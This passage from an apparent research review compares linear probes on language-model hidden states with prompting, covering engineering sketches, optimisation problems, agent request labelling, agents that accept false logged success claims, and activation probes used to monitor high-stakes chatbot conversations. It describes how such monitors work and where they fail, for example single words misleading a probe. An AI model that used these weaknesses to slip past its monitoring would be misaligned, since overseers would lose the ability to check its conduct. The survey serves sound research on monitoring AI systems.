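The third control trains classifiers on the entities' numerical parameters, without a language model. For pairs, a linear classifier scores 0.372, a multilayer network 0.560, and gradient-boosted trees 0.697. (Boosted trees are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.) With enough labels, the trees nearly match the probe on Llama's hidden states, which scores 0.717. The hidden states therefore add little that a flexible learner can't get from the parameters. Their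 advantage is that a linear probe can read the relation from them but not from the parameters.

Finally, Liang and colleagues shuffled the order in which the prompt lists the entities. Designers often draw connected parts one after another, so two entities close together in the list are probably more likely to have a constraint between them. Shuffling lowers the probes' scores by 0.107 to 0.129, which is more than half of what pretraining had added. The shuffled scores are still 0.059 to 0.100 above those of random networks given the original order, so the order doesn't explain all of the gain from pretraining. The comparison is conservative because only the random networks could use the order.

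Pretraining also helped on sketches from a second source, Fusion 360 Gallery, where three of the models outperformed random networks by 0.118 to 0.160.

### Dividing up the gap with 400 labels

In the main comparison, the probe gets tens of thousands of labels and the prompt gets none. Liang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on three of the models, with 50 labelled pairs per class (400 in all). They used these pairs to train the language model, a probe on its frozen hidden states, and boosted trees on the input.

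To train the model they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of fine-tuning. It leaves each weight matrix W in place and learns a correction to it,

W′ = W + sBA,

where s is a fixed scale and the matrices B and A are so narrow, here with a rank of 16, that they hold few numbers compared with W. After ten passes through the 400 pairs, the model answers the same prompts as before. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

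| Predictor | Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0.089 |
| Answer with solved examples in the prompt | 4 | 0.138 |
| Answer after content-free calibration | 0 | 0.259 |
| Trees on the numbers in the prompt | 400 | 0.446 |
| Trees on the raw geometry | 400 | 0.484 |
| Probe on frozen hidden states | 400 | 0.611 |
| Answer after LoRA | 400 | 0.637 |
| Probe with the full training data | up to about 90,000 | 0.691 |

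The full gap is 0.691 − 0.089 = 0.602. Trees trained on the raw geometry score 0.395 more than the unaided answer, so labels and an ordinary learner can account for 66 per cent of the gap. Replacing the geometry with hidden states, with the same number of labels, adds 0.127, or 21 per cent. Training the probe on the rest of the labels adds the last 0.080, or 13 per cent.

These shares depend on the order of the comparisons. Calibration recovers 0.170 without labelled data, and some of that must overlap with the share attributed to the trees, since any classifier trained on balanced data learns to use all eight labels.

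Four solved examples add only 0.049, but four examples can't illustrate eight classes. Liang and colleagues tried this on only one model and didn't combine it with calibration. They also didn't try prompts with dozens or hundreds of examples, so the gap between a frozen probe and a prompt with the same number of labelled examples remains unknown for this task. Training a small classifier on the eight label scores alone, as Buckmann and Hill did with two logits, would show how much of the relation those scores contain.

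The other two models give similar results. With 400 labels, trees on the raw geometry score 0.475, probes score 0.627 for Llama and 0.624 for OLMo, and fine-tuned answers score 0.680 and 0.699, respectively. Using the hidden states therefore reduces the number of labels needed, which is the kind of advantage that theories of usable information measure. The trees eventually reach about the same level, but they need far more examples.

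In all three models, the fine-tuned answer is better than the probe trained on the same 400 pairs, by 2.6 to 7.5 points. The models can therefore produce the right labels as text after a little training. But LoRA changes the hidden states as well as the path from them to the answer, so this result doesn't show that the models had already represented the relations and only lacked a way to report them. Liang and colleagues make this point and suggest comparing the hidden states before and after fine-tuning.

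### Patching and steering

So far the evidence is about correlation. To see what the hidden states do, Liang and colleagues changed them while the model was running.

In activation patching, a researcher damages the input, then restores one hidden state from an undamaged run and checks what recovers. Liang and colleagues added strong noise to the input vectors of one entity in a pair, and kept the examples where this changed the probe's prediction, which left 127 to 147 for each of three models. They then restored that entity's hidden states at a single layer. Restoring them at layer 4 brought back the original prediction in 75 to 84 per cent of examples. Restoring them at the layer used by the probe did so in only 44 to 58 per cent, even though this made half of the probe's input identical to the undamaged run. By that depth, the damage had probably spread to the other entity through attention.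 The damage also changed the prediction for about 35 per cent of the tested pairs that did not include the damaged entity.

The patching experiment shows how information about an entity moves through the layers. But Liang and colleagues measured the effect of patching only on the probe's prediction, not on the model's own answer, so the experiment can't show that the model uses the relation when it answers.

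Their steering experiment does look at the answer. Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states in the hope of pushing the output in a chosen direction. For a change from label a to label b, the vector is the normalised difference between the average hidden states of the two classes,

d = (μ_b − μ_a) / ‖μ_b − μ_a‖,

and the researchers add αd at both entities, with α up to 8. They tried to turn "NoConstraint" into "Parallel" in 200 examples. At the highest strength, this worked in at most 7 per cent of cases, and random vectors of the same length did about as well, with up to 8.2 per cent. For the task on whole sketches, no answer ever changed to the intended label.

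Adding the vector at layer 4 did change 88 per cent of Llama's answers, compared with 32 per cent for random vectors, but rarely to "Parallel". In Qwen2.5-3B it changed only 5 per cent, so the push may have been too weak. "Parallel" was also a difficult target, because Qwen2.5-3B had never given that answer for any of the 250 parallel pairs, and the other two models had done so for about 7 per cent. A shift that moves the hidden state toward the right class may still be too small to overcome such a strong bias against the word.

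A probe can succeed where steering fails because the two depend on different properties of a direction. Let f(h) be the model's logit for "Parallel" minus its logit for "NoConstraint", as a function of a hidden state h in some middle layer. A small step along a direction v changes it by

f(h + αv) − f(h) ≈ α ∇f(h)·v,

where the gradient ∇f(h) depends on all the layers above. Fitting a probe selects a direction w along which the labelled examples differ, and nothing in the fitting makes ∇f(h)·w large. If it is near zero, the later layers barely respond to movement along w, and the model's answer can be wrong while the probe is right.

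*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found many such directions. It restricted linear probes to the part of the hidden state that most affects later computation. These probes steered the model much better than ordinary ones, particularly in early and middle layers, and detected the concept almost as well.

The choice of vector probably doesn't explain the failure on sketches. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested directions ranging from the plain difference of class averages, which Liang and colleagues used, to a version adjusted for how the hidden states vary. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the plain difference than the best probing direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But eight geometric relations may not each have a single direction that works for every pair, though sentiment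 might.

### Removing a property from the hidden states

Another way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the hidden states and check whether the model's predictions get worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property in the last layer, then projected the hidden states to remove the directions the classifier used. They repeated these two steps until no new classifier could do better than always guessing the most common class, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

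A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent from always guessing the most common class. Deleting this property barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Deleting coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it to 61.9 per cent, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion lowered prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to draw strong conclusions about the general relationship.

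The method can delete too much. It removed hundreds of directions for some properties, and BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than deleting the targeted ones. They then used a more precise method, which deletes one direction per class. For fine-grained parts of speech, word prediction accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent, compared with 14.6 under the old method, and random deletion barely reduced it. So BERT does use parts of speech to predict words, but much less than the original results suggested.

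This correction doesn't change the result for phrase boundaries, because deleting too much would cause damage and in that case there was none. But the result has narrower limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last. And when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered its score by about one point.

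Nobody seems to have tried deleting the relation from a model's hidden states for the sketches. Doing this with Qwen3.5-9B, the model with the best answers, would show whether its correct answers depend on what the probe detects.

### Features of optimisation problems

Geometry questions require a model to compare two entities, while many optimisation problems require sums, counts or averages over a long list. These are easy for a program to compute but hard for a model that must answer in a few tokens. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, compared answers and probes on 1,341 instances of four standard problems: packing items into bins, colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, scheduling jobs on machines, and filling a knapsack. They tested five models from Meta's Llama and OpenAI's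 gpt-oss families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

Each model had to state features of a problem instance, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 1 per cent of the true value. Some features appear in the text, such as the number of nodes in a graph. Others take a little work, such as finding the heaviest item, and the hardest require a calculation over the data. All the models copied stated values reliably, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to compute anything. Larger models did better on the intermediate features but only slightly better on the hardest. Asking for a few sentences of reasoning made the 3-billion-parameter model less accurate and the 70-billion-parameter model more accurate.

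For hard features, the gpt-oss models often declined to give a number, which the prompt allowed. They had at most 1,024 tokens for reasoning, too few to list the 1,902 edges of one example graph in the paper. Failures on such features are therefore partly due to the token limit.

Da Ros and colleagues ran each instance through the models without a question, pooled the last layer's hidden states into one vector, and trained three kinds of regression probes on these vectors. The probes recovered some features that the models could not state, mostly ones that require computation. For the other features, the models' direct answers were as good or better. In their discussion, the researchers report "consistently lower error" for probes, but in their results section they conclude that neither method is better throughout, which is the safer reading.

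A probe can succeed here without the model having done the calculation. The average number of edges per node counts as a hard feature, but it is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, and both numbers are in the first line of the file. For the example graph, with 100 nodes, that gives 2 × 1,902 / 100 = 38.04. A probe that can roughly recover the two stated numbers can also estimate the average. Features may also be correlated in the benchmark, with large instances tending to have large values of everything, and Da Ros and colleagues warn that their probes may exploit such correlations. The probes could learn them from labelled examples, which the prompts did not include.

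The researchers then used the same hidden states for a practical task. Different algorithms suit different instances, and a classifier that predicts the best one in advance can save work. For colouring graphs, for example, the choice was between two methods with complementary strengths. A prediction counts as correct if it names any of the algorithms that tie for the best result:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷᵢ ∈ Sᵢ],

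where ŷᵢ is the predicted algorithm for instance i and Sᵢ is the set of winners. Da Ros and colleagues trained the same classifiers on hidden states and on features that specialists had designed for each problem.

The hidden states matched the specialists' features. The only significant difference was in bin packing, where the hidden states were 4.1 points more accurate. This is useful for someone with an unfamiliar problem and no ready-made features, because the same language model could process all four problems without modification. When features exist, a program can compute them in milliseconds or less, while the models took up to several seconds to state one.

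Matching the specialists was not very hard, however, because different sets of features tend to score alike when there is little accuracy to gain. Across all the comparisons, the best type of classifier was only 4.1 points more accurate than always choosing the algorithm that wins most often, and logistic regression only 1.4 points. The study also never prompted the models to choose an algorithm, so this part measures the value of hidden states but not an elicitation gap.

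Changing which of the five language models supplied the hidden states made no significant difference either, although the largest was forty times the size of the smallest. This would be expected if the classifiers relied on simple properties, such as the size of an instance, which even an untrained network might preserve. In the sketch study, random networks came within about 0.05 of the pretrained ones at classifying whole sketches. Da Ros and colleagues did not include random networks, so their results can't show how much of the match with specialists' features depends on pretraining.

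## What an agent's request needs and whether its action worked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out requests with tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. It has to judge what a request needs before it acts and, afterwards, whether the action worked. Choo and colleagues studied the first judgement, and *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studied the second. In both studies, probes scored higher than the models' own answers. In the first, a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe achieved most of the same improvement. The second gives better evidence that prompting misses something probes can find, because in two of its three settings the models did badly even when asked directly.

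### Three questions about a request

Choo and colleagues sort requests with three yes-or-no questions, in a scheme they call TACIT:

- Does the request need outside information? "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" does, but "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" does not.
- Does it need processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison? One example asks how many stamps are in four books of 10 and six books of 15.
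- Does it change anything? "Can you set a new alarm for me at 17:15?" does.

The three yes-or-no answers define eight classes. All three answers are yes for a request to look up this month's utility bills and pay the highest one.

The training set has 1,600 queries, 200 in each class. Half come mainly from existing benchmarks, where a query's style can reveal its class. For the other half, GPT-5-mini wrote eight queries about each scenario, one per class, so that the topic alone doesn't reveal the class. Of the 920 test queries, 320 are about new scenarios in the same 20 domains, 400 are from five other domains, and 200 are based on benchmarks that the training set did not use.

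For each of four models, the researchers fitted a separate probe for each question on the hidden state at the last token, and chose its layer using 160 validation queries. They also prompted each model to write the three labels, giving it definitions and four solved examples. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

| Model | Probe (%) | Written answer (%) | Gap (points) |
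|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 59.7 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 69.5 | 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 54.3 | 38.2 |

Requiring three correct labels at once makes the gap look larger. For Llama, the only model with separate results for each question, the gap is 18.5 points for outside information, 8.5 for processing and 1.2 for changes, or 9.4 on average.

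Choo and colleagues also report how often the probe and Llama's written answer agree. Both were right on about 64 per cent of queries and both wrong on about 2 per cent. The probe alone was right on 29.6 per cent, and the written answer alone on 3.6 per cent. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would give almost the same split, 30.0 and 4.1 per cent. The breakdown therefore adds little to the overall scores, except that it shows the queries Llama mislabels are hardly more difficult for the probe than the rest. The probe was right on about 93 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent of those Llama labelled correctly.

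### What 1,600 labels can teach

The researchers trained three text classifiers on the same 1,600 labelled queries, without using any of the four models' hidden states. The best classifier, which counts short sequences of words and characters, scored 86.0 per cent, 17 to 32 points above the written answers and 7 to 9 points below the probes. Training an ordinary classifier on labelled text can therefore account for 65 to 83 per cent of the gap between the written answers and the probes, depending on the model. For engineering sketches, the share was about two-thirds.

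Labels may help so much partly because TACIT has its own conventions. Under its Literal Verb Rule, "find a hotel" is labeled as changing nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. When a query contains one verb that changes something and one that doesn't, as in "check availability and book", the verb that changes something decides the label. A sensible person could disagree with these conventions, but a probe can learn them from 1,600 examples.

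But the prompt includes the full Literal Verb Rule. The rule also applies only to the question about changes, where Llama's gap is 1.2 points, so it can't explain much of the total gap. Models may also find this question easy because the verb in a request already guides their behaviour. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that replacing one verb in a request, such as "write" with "discuss", reliably reversed a model's decision to call a tool.

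The conventions for the other two questions are less intuitive. Setting an alarm for 17:15 needs no outside information because the request contains every detail. Buying an economy ticket from Los Angeles to New York on a given date needs it because the agent must search for a suitable flight. Any fact that can change over time also counts as outside information, even if the model can state it without looking it up. Booking the appointment closest to noon requires processing, but booking the first available one does not.

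Choo and colleagues did not always follow these conventions. Their definitions treat "latest" as a ranking, which is a kind of processing, but they gave GPT-5-mini a request for "my latest order status" as one example of a request without processing.

The prompt explains all these conventions too, and includes about twenty short phrases labelled on a single question. That may still not be enough for a model to apply them consistently. *When does In-context Learning Fall Short and Why?* (2023) tested language models on 18 tasks whose instructions take people several hours to master. Prompting mostly scored less than half as well as the best existing methods, while fine-tuned models did decently. The paper attributes this partly to models understanding the label scheme differently from people. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models tested are now old and TACIT's definitions are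 much shorter.

The four solved examples in the prompt cover only four of the eight classes. Three examples need outside information, and the fourth asks for an alarm. None is a simple factual question or a sum that the model could answer by itself. This selection might push models towards saying that a request needs outside information, which would fit the large gap on that question. The paper doesn't break down the written answers by class or show which way the errors go, so we can't check this.

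The paper's appendices do not vary the prompt or the number of examples either. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the gap with one fixed prompt, and that the models might give the right labels with another prompt or after training. Including one example of each class would be a simple improvement, and a prompt has room for many more.

The two readouts also come from different inputs. The probe uses hidden states from the query alone, while the model writes its answer after also processing the definitions and examples. A probe on the last token of the full prompt would show whether the model has computed the labels by the time it starts to write.

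### Harder requests

Choo and colleagues collected 220 deceptive queries to test whether the probes rely on superficial wording. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels. In one query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live data, but the answer is in the query.

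The probes scored between 58.2 and 62.3 per cent on these queries and the best text classifier scored 38.6 per cent, so the probes led by 19.6 to 23.6 points. Their lead on the main test was less than half as large. The larger lead on these queries is the best evidence in the study that the hidden states contain more information than the text classifiers can extract from the wording.

The probes' scores also fell by 30 to 34 points from the main test, so they too rely on misleading cues. On the queries that targeted each question, Llama's probe was still right 97 per cent of the time about changes, but only 73 per cent about outside information and 67 per cent about processing. Random guessing would be right half the time.

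The researchers did not collect written answers for the deceptive queries, so the gap on them cannot be measured. A model with the definitions in its prompt might handle the "Current Stock" query better than a probe that has learned to associate "current" with live data. If so, the gap on such queries would be smaller than on the main test, or negative.

Other studies have probed for a simpler property, whether an agent needs a tool at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe on the last token's hidden states from all layers, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The AUC stayed above 0.9 even where the model completely failed to express the need for a tool in its output.

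Results are weaker in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which tested individual steps from agents' work. Its probes used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a small number of active features. By its published counts, the probes' predictions were right 75 per cent of the time for a gpt-oss model and 71 per cent for a Gemma model. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about half the time. The methods differ too much to compare the results directly, but short, self-contained queries like those in TACIT may be unusually easy.

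### Whether the last step worked

The label in *Claim Laundering* depends on what happened in the environment, so there is no labeling convention to learn. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues studied decision models, which choose an agent's next step from a fixed list by giving each option a probability in a single forward pass. The model's input contains the goal, a log of the agent's earlier actions, and a description of the current screen or surroundings.

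The action log and the screen description can conflict when an action fails silently, for example because a tap missed its button. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The log includes a tap on the switch and a note that the task is complete, but the screen description lists the switch as off. The decision model assigned a probability of 0.65 to stopping, as if the task were done. A probe on its hidden state, trained on other goals, assigned a probability of 0.00 to the step having worked.

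The researchers built 1,235 such decision points in three settings: text descriptions of real Android screens, household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and the simulated online shop WebShop. Each has five versions that differ in whether the action worked, whether the log includes it, and whether the log also claims success.

When the action had failed but the log recorded it as successful, the four main models stopped, moved on or made the purchase in 53 to 100 per cent of cases. On phones, adding the failed action to the log roughly tripled the probability that the model decider-4b assigned to stopping, while changing the screen to one where the action had worked raised it by only about 5 per cent.

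The table gives AUCs for telling successful steps from failed ones when both are logged as successes. A model's own score is the probability it gives to stopping, moving on or buying. The fourth model, Jev, is missing because its weights are closed.

| Model | Phones: own score | Phones: probe | ALFWorld: own score | ALFWorld: probe | WebShop: own score | WebShop: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
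| decider-4b | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Kev-4B | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| decider-12b | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The two scores measure slightly different things, since the model was choosing what to do next and the probe was trained to predict whether the last step worked. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore also asked the models an extra yes-or-no question about whether the step had worked. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on successful and failed steps. On phones, the three models scored 0.60 to 0.62 when asked and 0.71 to 0.73 with the probe. In WebShop, the direct question gave 0.50 to 0.66 and the probe gave 1.00. In ALFWorld, decider-4b scored 0.97 when asked, almost as well as the probe. So a direct question can elicit the information in ALFWorld but largely fails on phones and in WebShop, at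 least with the one wording tested in each setting.

An activation-patching experiment measured the layer at which each part of the input begins to affect the decision. On phones, copying decider-4b's hidden state at layer 24 of 32 from a paired input restored 60 per cent of the screen's effect, but only 25 per cent of the effect of a false claim of success. Copying it at layer 30 restored 62 per cent of the claim's effect. Unlike the patching experiment on sketches, this one measured changes in the model's own output.

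### Obvious cues and trained outputs

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the perfect probe scores. A failed action in ALFWorld produces the message "Nothing happens.", and the WebShop page lists the required options as unselected. A classifier trained on the input text also has an AUC of 1.00 in both settings, so the probes reveal nothing there that isn't already in the text. The results do show that the models often ignore this visible evidence.

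It is harder to tell from a phone screen whether an action worked, because phone screens contain no standard failure message. A text classifier had an AUC of just 0.59, but it was given only the words on the screen and not the goal. Whether a step worked depends on how the screen relates to the goal.

The paper compares this 0.59 with the probes' 0.77 to 0.80 on all five versions of each decision point. The log alone is a useful clue there, because one of the three unsuccessful versions has no logged action. A classifier that knew only whether the log contained the action would have an AUC of

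⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½ = 0.67.

The models' own scores on the same states are 0.63 to 0.69, about what this clue alone would give. In the table above, both kinds of step have the same log, so the probes' scores of 0.74 to 0.79 can't come from this clue. A text classifier given the goal, the log and the screen would be a better baseline for those figures.

Ten labelled episodes, or 50 states, were enough for the phone probe to beat the model's own score. But the labels had to come from similar data. A probe trained on artificial template states had an AUC of only 0.63 on real phone screens.

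Training the model itself worked better than probing it. The researchers fine-tuned decider-4b with LoRA on 2,755 phone states, about as many as the probe had for training. On apps the model had not seen, the AUC of its answers rose from 0.50 to 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model. Fine-tuned answers had also beaten probes on the sketches. The improvement did not carry over to decisions in the other settings, where the model still moved on or bought after at least 91 per cent of the failures that came with a false claim.

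### Using the probe to stop an agent

A better AUC is useful only if the agent then completes more tasks. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the probe to veto decisions by decider-4b. When the model proposed to stop, move on or buy and the probe gave a low probability that the last step had worked, the agent took another action instead. They made 30 per cent of the relevant actions fail silently in ALFWorld and WebShop, and 40 per cent of first attempts in a phone simulator, so that failures would be common enough to measure. The rate of such failures in normal use is unknown. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

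| Check on the decision | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Asking the model whether the step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| Random vetoes at a similar rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |
| Probe trained on the paired versions | not tested | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| Probe trained on states from the same environment | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |

Asking the model worked as well as the probe in two of the three settings, though it required an extra question for each decision. In the phone simulator, a separate 9-billion-parameter language model acting as a judge also did about as well, scoring 81.5 per cent. The probe had a clear advantage over asking only in WebShop.

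The gain in ALFWorld is weak evidence of the probe's accuracy, because vetoing steps at random produced most of the same gain. About 80 per cent of the steps the probe checked there had failed, so trying again was usually right.

The WebShop result depended on where the training data came from. The probe trained on the paired versions had a perfect AUC on held-out examples of the same kind. When the agent was running, however, the probe blocked 95 per cent of purchases, and the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no check. Unlike the paired examples, the agent's live logs included a written thought at every step, and they recorded different sequences of pages. Retraining the probe on 480 states from the agent's own attempts at other shopping goals raised the completion rate from 2.5 to 13.5 per cent.

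## Comparisons in which prompting or the plain text does as well

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a probe to stop agents from acting on failed steps, but asking the model worked just as well in two of three settings. Prompting also does as well as a probe in some comparisons on other tasks, even when the probe is trained on thousands of labels. In other comparisons, a predictor that receives only the text does as well as one that uses hidden states.

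### Detecting high-stakes conversations

A company that runs a chatbot may want to detect conversations in which a bad reply could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models on this task.

To make training data, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same subject and the same kinds of people. In one pair, a teacher's class discovers that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then turned each situation into messages in several languages, tones and lengths. The researchers removed ambiguous messages and those that a word-count classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor". The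 training set has about 8,000 messages.

The test data come from six existing collections, including medical transcripts, conversations with tool-using assistants, and attempts to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, and half of them are high-stakes.

The main probes use layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. A conversation can run to thousands of tokens, so the researchers tried six ways of combining the hidden states. A probe on the last token alone did consistently poorly. They settled on an attention probe, which learns two directions, v and q, and computes

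score = Σₛ aₛ (v·hₛ), with aₛ = exp(q·hₛ) / Σₜ exp(q·hₜ),

where hₛ is the hidden state at token s. The direction v scores each token for high stakes, and q sets how much the token counts. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" received the most weight, so the probe rated the message as low-stakes.

For the prompted baseline, the researchers asked a model to classify the conversation as high or low stakes and compared the probabilities of the two replies. They wrote four prompts and used development data to choose one for each model. They also replaced the unembedding matrix with a classifier in models with up to 12 billion parameters, then fine-tuned these models on the synthetic messages.

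Averaged over the six test sets, prompting Llama 3.3 70B gives an AUC of 0.929, slightly above the 0.916 of the probe on the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe is slightly better, with 0.887 against 0.877. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes may be particularly valuable for smaller models, where prompting is less effective. The results are consistent with this, since the prompted AUC is 0.052 higher for the 70B model than for the 8B model, while the probe's is only 0.029 higher.

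But two models are too few to establish a trend with size. These two also differ in version, training and prompt wording, and each gap is only about one point. A third model, Gemma 3 27B, fits the pattern, since its probe scores 0.913 and its prompted answers are among the best in the study. Results on other tasks conflict. On the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues, the probe's lead nearly disappeared in a larger model, but the mean gap on economic statistics was the same for the 8B and the 70B Llama.

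A table in the paper's appendix gives different scores for the prompts, also averaged over the six test sets, of 0.916 for the 8B model and 0.970 for the 70B. By these scores, prompting beats the probe by 2.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 for the 70B. The main text fits the lower scores given earlier better, because it lists the prompted 8B model among those that the 70B probe outperforms. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, so the 8B result is weak evidence of any gap in the probe's favour.

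The probe should have benefited from training on 8,000 examples labelled by GPT-4o, which also labelled the test data. The prompts used labels only to choose among four wordings. However, the probe's examples were synthetic, which put it at a disadvantage. When McKenzie and colleagues trained it further on conversations from the same sources as the test data, just 32 examples improved it, and with more it overtook the prompted 70B model. They did not give the language models those extra examples, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

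The best language-model baseline also beats the best probe when false alarms must be rare, which the average AUC does not show. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the probe catches 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the baseline catches 55 per cent. Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency". It still did far better than a word-count classifier trained on the same messages, so on this task the hidden states are more useful than simple features of the text.

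### What the probe saves

The case for the probe here rests mainly on cost. For a conversation of S tokens, McKenzie and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations as roughly

prompting Llama 3.3 70B: 1.4 × 10¹¹ · S

prompting Llama 3.1 8B: 1.6 × 10¹⁰ · S

attention probe: 1.6 × 10⁴ · S.

The probe thus takes about 8.5 million times less compute than prompting the large model and a million times less than prompting the small one. These estimates leave out training. They also leave out the compute for the hidden states, because the monitored chatbot is Llama 3.3 70B, which produces them anyway. Someone monitoring a different chatbot would first have to run the conversation through 31 layers of Llama, which would eliminate most of the saving. Prompting might also take less compute than estimated. The prompted model processes the whole conversation again in a new format, and adding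 the question to the end of the original conversation could avoid this, though it might change the accuracy.

A probe that takes little compute can also reduce how often a model that needs much more has to run. McKenzie and colleagues ran a probe on every conversation, sent only those with scores closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores for those. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, checking 40 per cent of conversations this way did as well as having the model check all of them. No such combination beat the prompted 70B model on its own.

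### Probing after a task prompt

Monitoring can also combine the two methods, by prompting the model with a question and then probing the resulting hidden states. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling right from wrong answers to obscure factual questions, and judging whether a film review is positive.

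They put each passage in a prompt that ended with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and scored the answer as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". This needs no labels, but it requires another pass through the model for every passage. A plain probe uses hidden states from the original pass and adds almost no computation, but it has to be trained. Their third method, prompted probing, fits a probe to the hidden state at the last token after the question. The model's "Yes" or "No" comes from the same token, so these two methods share an input, which was not true in many of the comparisons in earlier sections.

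Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but with enough labels all the probes could beat it, by the widest margin on factual questions. Prompted probes, which read the hidden states after a question about the concept, needed fewer labels than plain probes, and their advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. They also generalised well from English passages to other languages. Cho and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-J, whose hidden states gave better classifications when the prompt described the task. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question causes the model to gather information about the concept at the last token. A good prompt and a probe can therefore work together, and once a monitor has run the extra pass for the question, the probe adds almost no compute.

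The extra pass need not be repeated in full for every question. If the question comes only after the passage, the model can process the passage once and reuse the result, so the cost of monitoring for N categories is about

cost of the passage + N × cost of a short question.

Putting a question before the passage as well gives N full passes, and it improved the probes only slightly.

If even one extra pass requires too much compute, a sparse autoencoder is another way to improve on the plain probe. Tillman and Mossing recorded each autoencoder feature's highest value in the passage and fitted a probe to the 1,000 most useful features. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as prompted probing. But the autoencoder took 136 billion tokens to pre-train, and the method generalised poorly from English to other languages.

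Tillman and Mossing also added between 1 and 32 solved examples to the prompt. These did not improve the model's answers, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make them worse. This is one of the few comparisons in which the prompt included a meaningful number of labeled examples, but many of the moderation passages are hundreds of tokens long, and the length of the prompt may itself have hurt performance. The researchers put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering, so they say their estimates of how well prompting works are probably too low.

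Another test checked whether the model's answer contained anything that the prompted probe had missed. A classifier that received both the probe's score and the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits did about as well as the better of the two did alone.

The large lead on factual questions is harder to interpret. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions for which five sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. Whether an answer is correct then depends entirely on the question, so a probe could succeed by learning which kinds of question GPT-4o gets wrong. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that probes beat prompting more easily in Tillman and Mossing's study than in their own because the training data resembled the test data and the prompts were less carefully chosen. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions would help show whether the hidden states were needed.

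### Predicting correctness from the question

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* includes that kind of control. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema, and fall into three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts that the training text probably contained, and events after the training data ends. The obscure facts are included because small models often get recent events wrong, so a probe could otherwise predict wrong answers just by detecting a recent date.

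The study compares a probe on the last token of the question with four input-only baselines. The first counts words, the second uses simple features such as length and year, the third adds the subject, and the fourth also adds the category. The category reflects how difficult an annotator expected the question to be, so the fourth baseline has some information that isn't strictly in the text.

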